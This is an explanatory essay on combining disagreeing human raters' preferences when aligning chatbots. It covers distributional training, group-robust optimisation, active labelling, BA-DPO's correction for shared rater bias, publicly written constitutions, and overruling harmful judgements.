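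A developer can try to preserve the spread of views across the panel instead of choosing one rater's view. Ali and colleagues got a larger fall in toxicity by keeping every rating than by taking a majority vote. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) estimates the spread of views from pairwise comparisons and trains the model to reflect it, without knowing which group each rater belongs to.

Pairwise comparisons don't always contain enough information to identify a panel's values. Suppose half a panel ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The panel splits evenly on every pair, and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings were equally common, the panel would also split evenly on every pair, but a third of the experts would put B first. Asking some experts to rank all three replies would distinguish the two panels, but would require more reading.

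A chatbot that reproduces the spread of a panel's answers is also less predictable. It might ask a parent a question on Monday and give the same parent advice about boundaries on Tuesday. This would be dangerous on factual matters, because if 10% of a panel gave the wrong dose, the chatbot would give it about 10% of the time. When experts disagree about values, one reply that explains both approaches may serve the user better than a random choice between them.

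### Protecting the people a model serves worst

A model can perform well on average and still serve some people badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization as a method that gives the model a label for each group and trains it to reduce the largest penalty that any group's choices produce.

A group may have the largest penalty only because its choices are hard to predict. If its members choose at random, the average Bradley–Terry penalty can't fall below 0.69. For a group that agrees 90% of the time, it can fall to 0.33. Training could therefore concentrate on the first group without being able to help it, and serve the second group worse as a result. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* uses a separate benchmark for each group instead of relying on a single worst penalty.

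Another approach is to spend more of the labelling budget on the people a model understands least. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) start with a small model's guesses about each person's preferences. Three larger models estimate where those guesses are likely to be wrong, and the software then chooses which guesses to replace with the person's actual answers. The approximate value of an answer is

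$$\text{expected correction} \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where w is the priority the developer gives that person, U measures how accurately the data already represents them, and ρ controls how much extra weight the worst-served people receive. With ρ at −5, an equally large correction counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a U of 0.77 as for someone with a U of 0.87.

Ding and colleagues replaced 20% of the guesses and trained models on the resulting data. On average, the models achieved 75–86% of the improvement that came from replacing every guess, compared with 40–49% when the guesses to replace were chosen by the small model's own uncertainty. The people were simulated, with artificial preferences, so the saving may be smaller with a real panel.

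When the worst-served people got no extra weight, doubling the priority of a chosen tenth gave that tenth more than a third of the labels. The data represented them 9 to 10 points better, but the average score and the score for the worst-served people both fell. Changing these priorities affected the finished models much less than the data. In the two collections where the researchers tested this, each measure moved by no more than 0.13 points after training.

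### Removing a bias that everyone shares

None of these methods reliably removes a bias that the whole panel shares. BA-DPO, or bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation, is meant for that problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for each rater's bias to the usual formula:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } A) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k(d_A - d_B)\big)$$

The developer first names an attribute that shouldn't count as quality, such as being long. The variable d is 1 if a reply has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is how strongly the rater favours the attribute. Training estimates θ along with the other parameters, but the finished chatbot doesn't use θ.

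Suppose a reward model scores a long and a short reply equally, and the rater's bias toward long replies is one point. The formula predicts that the rater will pick the long reply 73% of the time, so that choice has little effect on training. Picking the short reply has about 2.7 times as much effect. When both replies are long or both are short, training proceeds as usual.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on a bias they had planted themselves. They signed replies with names associated with women or men and with Black or White people, then simulated 60 raters who mostly favoured some of the names. Before training, the models used each kind of name about equally often. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the share of women's names to 96–97%, while BA-DPO kept it between 49% and 55%. Across gender and race, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift.

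The researchers also used about 31,000 real judgements by 227 annotators, who tended to prefer longer replies. Ordinary training lengthened a small model's replies by 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and a larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of this increase. The right amount to remove is unclear, since longer replies are sometimes better.

A method that protects the worst-served group removed only 4–18% of the planted bias and none of the extra length. The method had no difference between groups to correct where every group shared the same preference.

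BA-DPO needs no extra comparisons and adds little computation. The researchers found no loss of quality where they could judge it separately from the attribute. But the method removes only the biases that the developer declares. When the researchers planted two biases and declared one, the method only partly removed that one and left the other in the model. It also normally keeps any bias the starting model already had.

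Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how raters' biases differ but not how large their shared bias is. If everyone on a panel favours long replies by one point, length may really be worth one point, or it may be worth nothing and the raters may all be biased by one point. The votes would be the same in both cases, so someone has to decide how much of the preference counts as bias, either by keeping the starting model's rate or by setting a target.

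Declaring length a bias may be fairly harmless. But if a developer declared "asks a question first" a bias and trained on a panel of exploratory therapists, BA-DPO would treat much of their clinical judgement as an error and leave the chatbot asking questions about as often as before. The same calculation would remove psychiatrist C's preference for disclaimers, whether or not C was right.

Ferrara and colleagues say the people affected should take part in this decision. They also suggest estimating the shared bias from a few judgements by raters known to be unbiased. That could work for drug doses, where evidence can identify reliable raters, but for the parent's message, choosing the unbiased therapists would mean deciding in advance which view of therapy is correct.

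### Letting the public set the principles

A developer could have the public decide such questions and ask experts to apply its decisions. Anthropic helped test part of this idea in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. It also concludes that developers don't seem to have meaningfully adopted this kind of public control.

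*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public model's performance as equal or better, but notes that the process is a form of majority rule. The chosen principles apply to every conversation, including those with people who voted against them.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each principle in a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and revising the document repeatedly. For example, the public might treat "don't confirm a user's delusions" as settled, and experts would then apply it consistently. If the public treated "explore feelings before giving advice" as contested, the chatbot could explain the disagreement or let the user choose.

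In simulations, this process still worked when half of the citizens had bad intentions, provided that 75% of the people in the deliberating body meant well. Simulated citizens don't get tired of meetings or misunderstand medicine, as real ones can, so this is only weak evidence about a real process.

Public deliberation also delays training and still leaves experts some discretion. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that asks a chatbot to encourage "a sense of brotherhood", which raters could interpret in many ways. A developer would need to try each principle on real cases, see where experts apply it differently and return the disputed cases to the public.

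### Views that should stay out of training

Some minority views shouldn't shape a chatbot at all. A physician might wrongly believe that blood thinners don't affect the risk of bleeding, or a rater might approve of instructions for self-harm. If 2% of a panel approved of a dangerous reply and the chatbot reproduced the panel's split of opinion in its replies, it would give that reply 20,000 times in a million such conversations.

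This is a good objection to preserving every view, but it doesn't justify relying on the majority. In the LMArena data, people overwhelmingly chose the less safe of two replies when the other refused a harmful request. In DICES, groups outside the majority often noticed dangers that the majority had accepted. If only one physician objects to a reply, that physician may be the only one who remembered that the patient takes a blood thinner.

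A developer can instead exclude a judgement for a stated reason, such as evidence that it is factually wrong or a published safety limit against serious harm, however many raters approve. Movva and colleagues showed how this might work by reversing up to 1,000 LMArena choices that most strongly favoured harmful replies over refusals. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no significant loss on other tests.

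The developer should keep the original choices and publish its reasons for overruling them, so that others can challenge the decision. Otherwise it could call any inconvenient preference unsafe. For instance, psychiatrist C might argue that disclaimers are a safety requirement, while A might call them a matter of taste. The developer could test whether disclaimers make users less likely to mistake the chatbot for a therapist or more likely to seek help. If disclaimers do neither, the developer would have little reason to impose C's rule on safety grounds.
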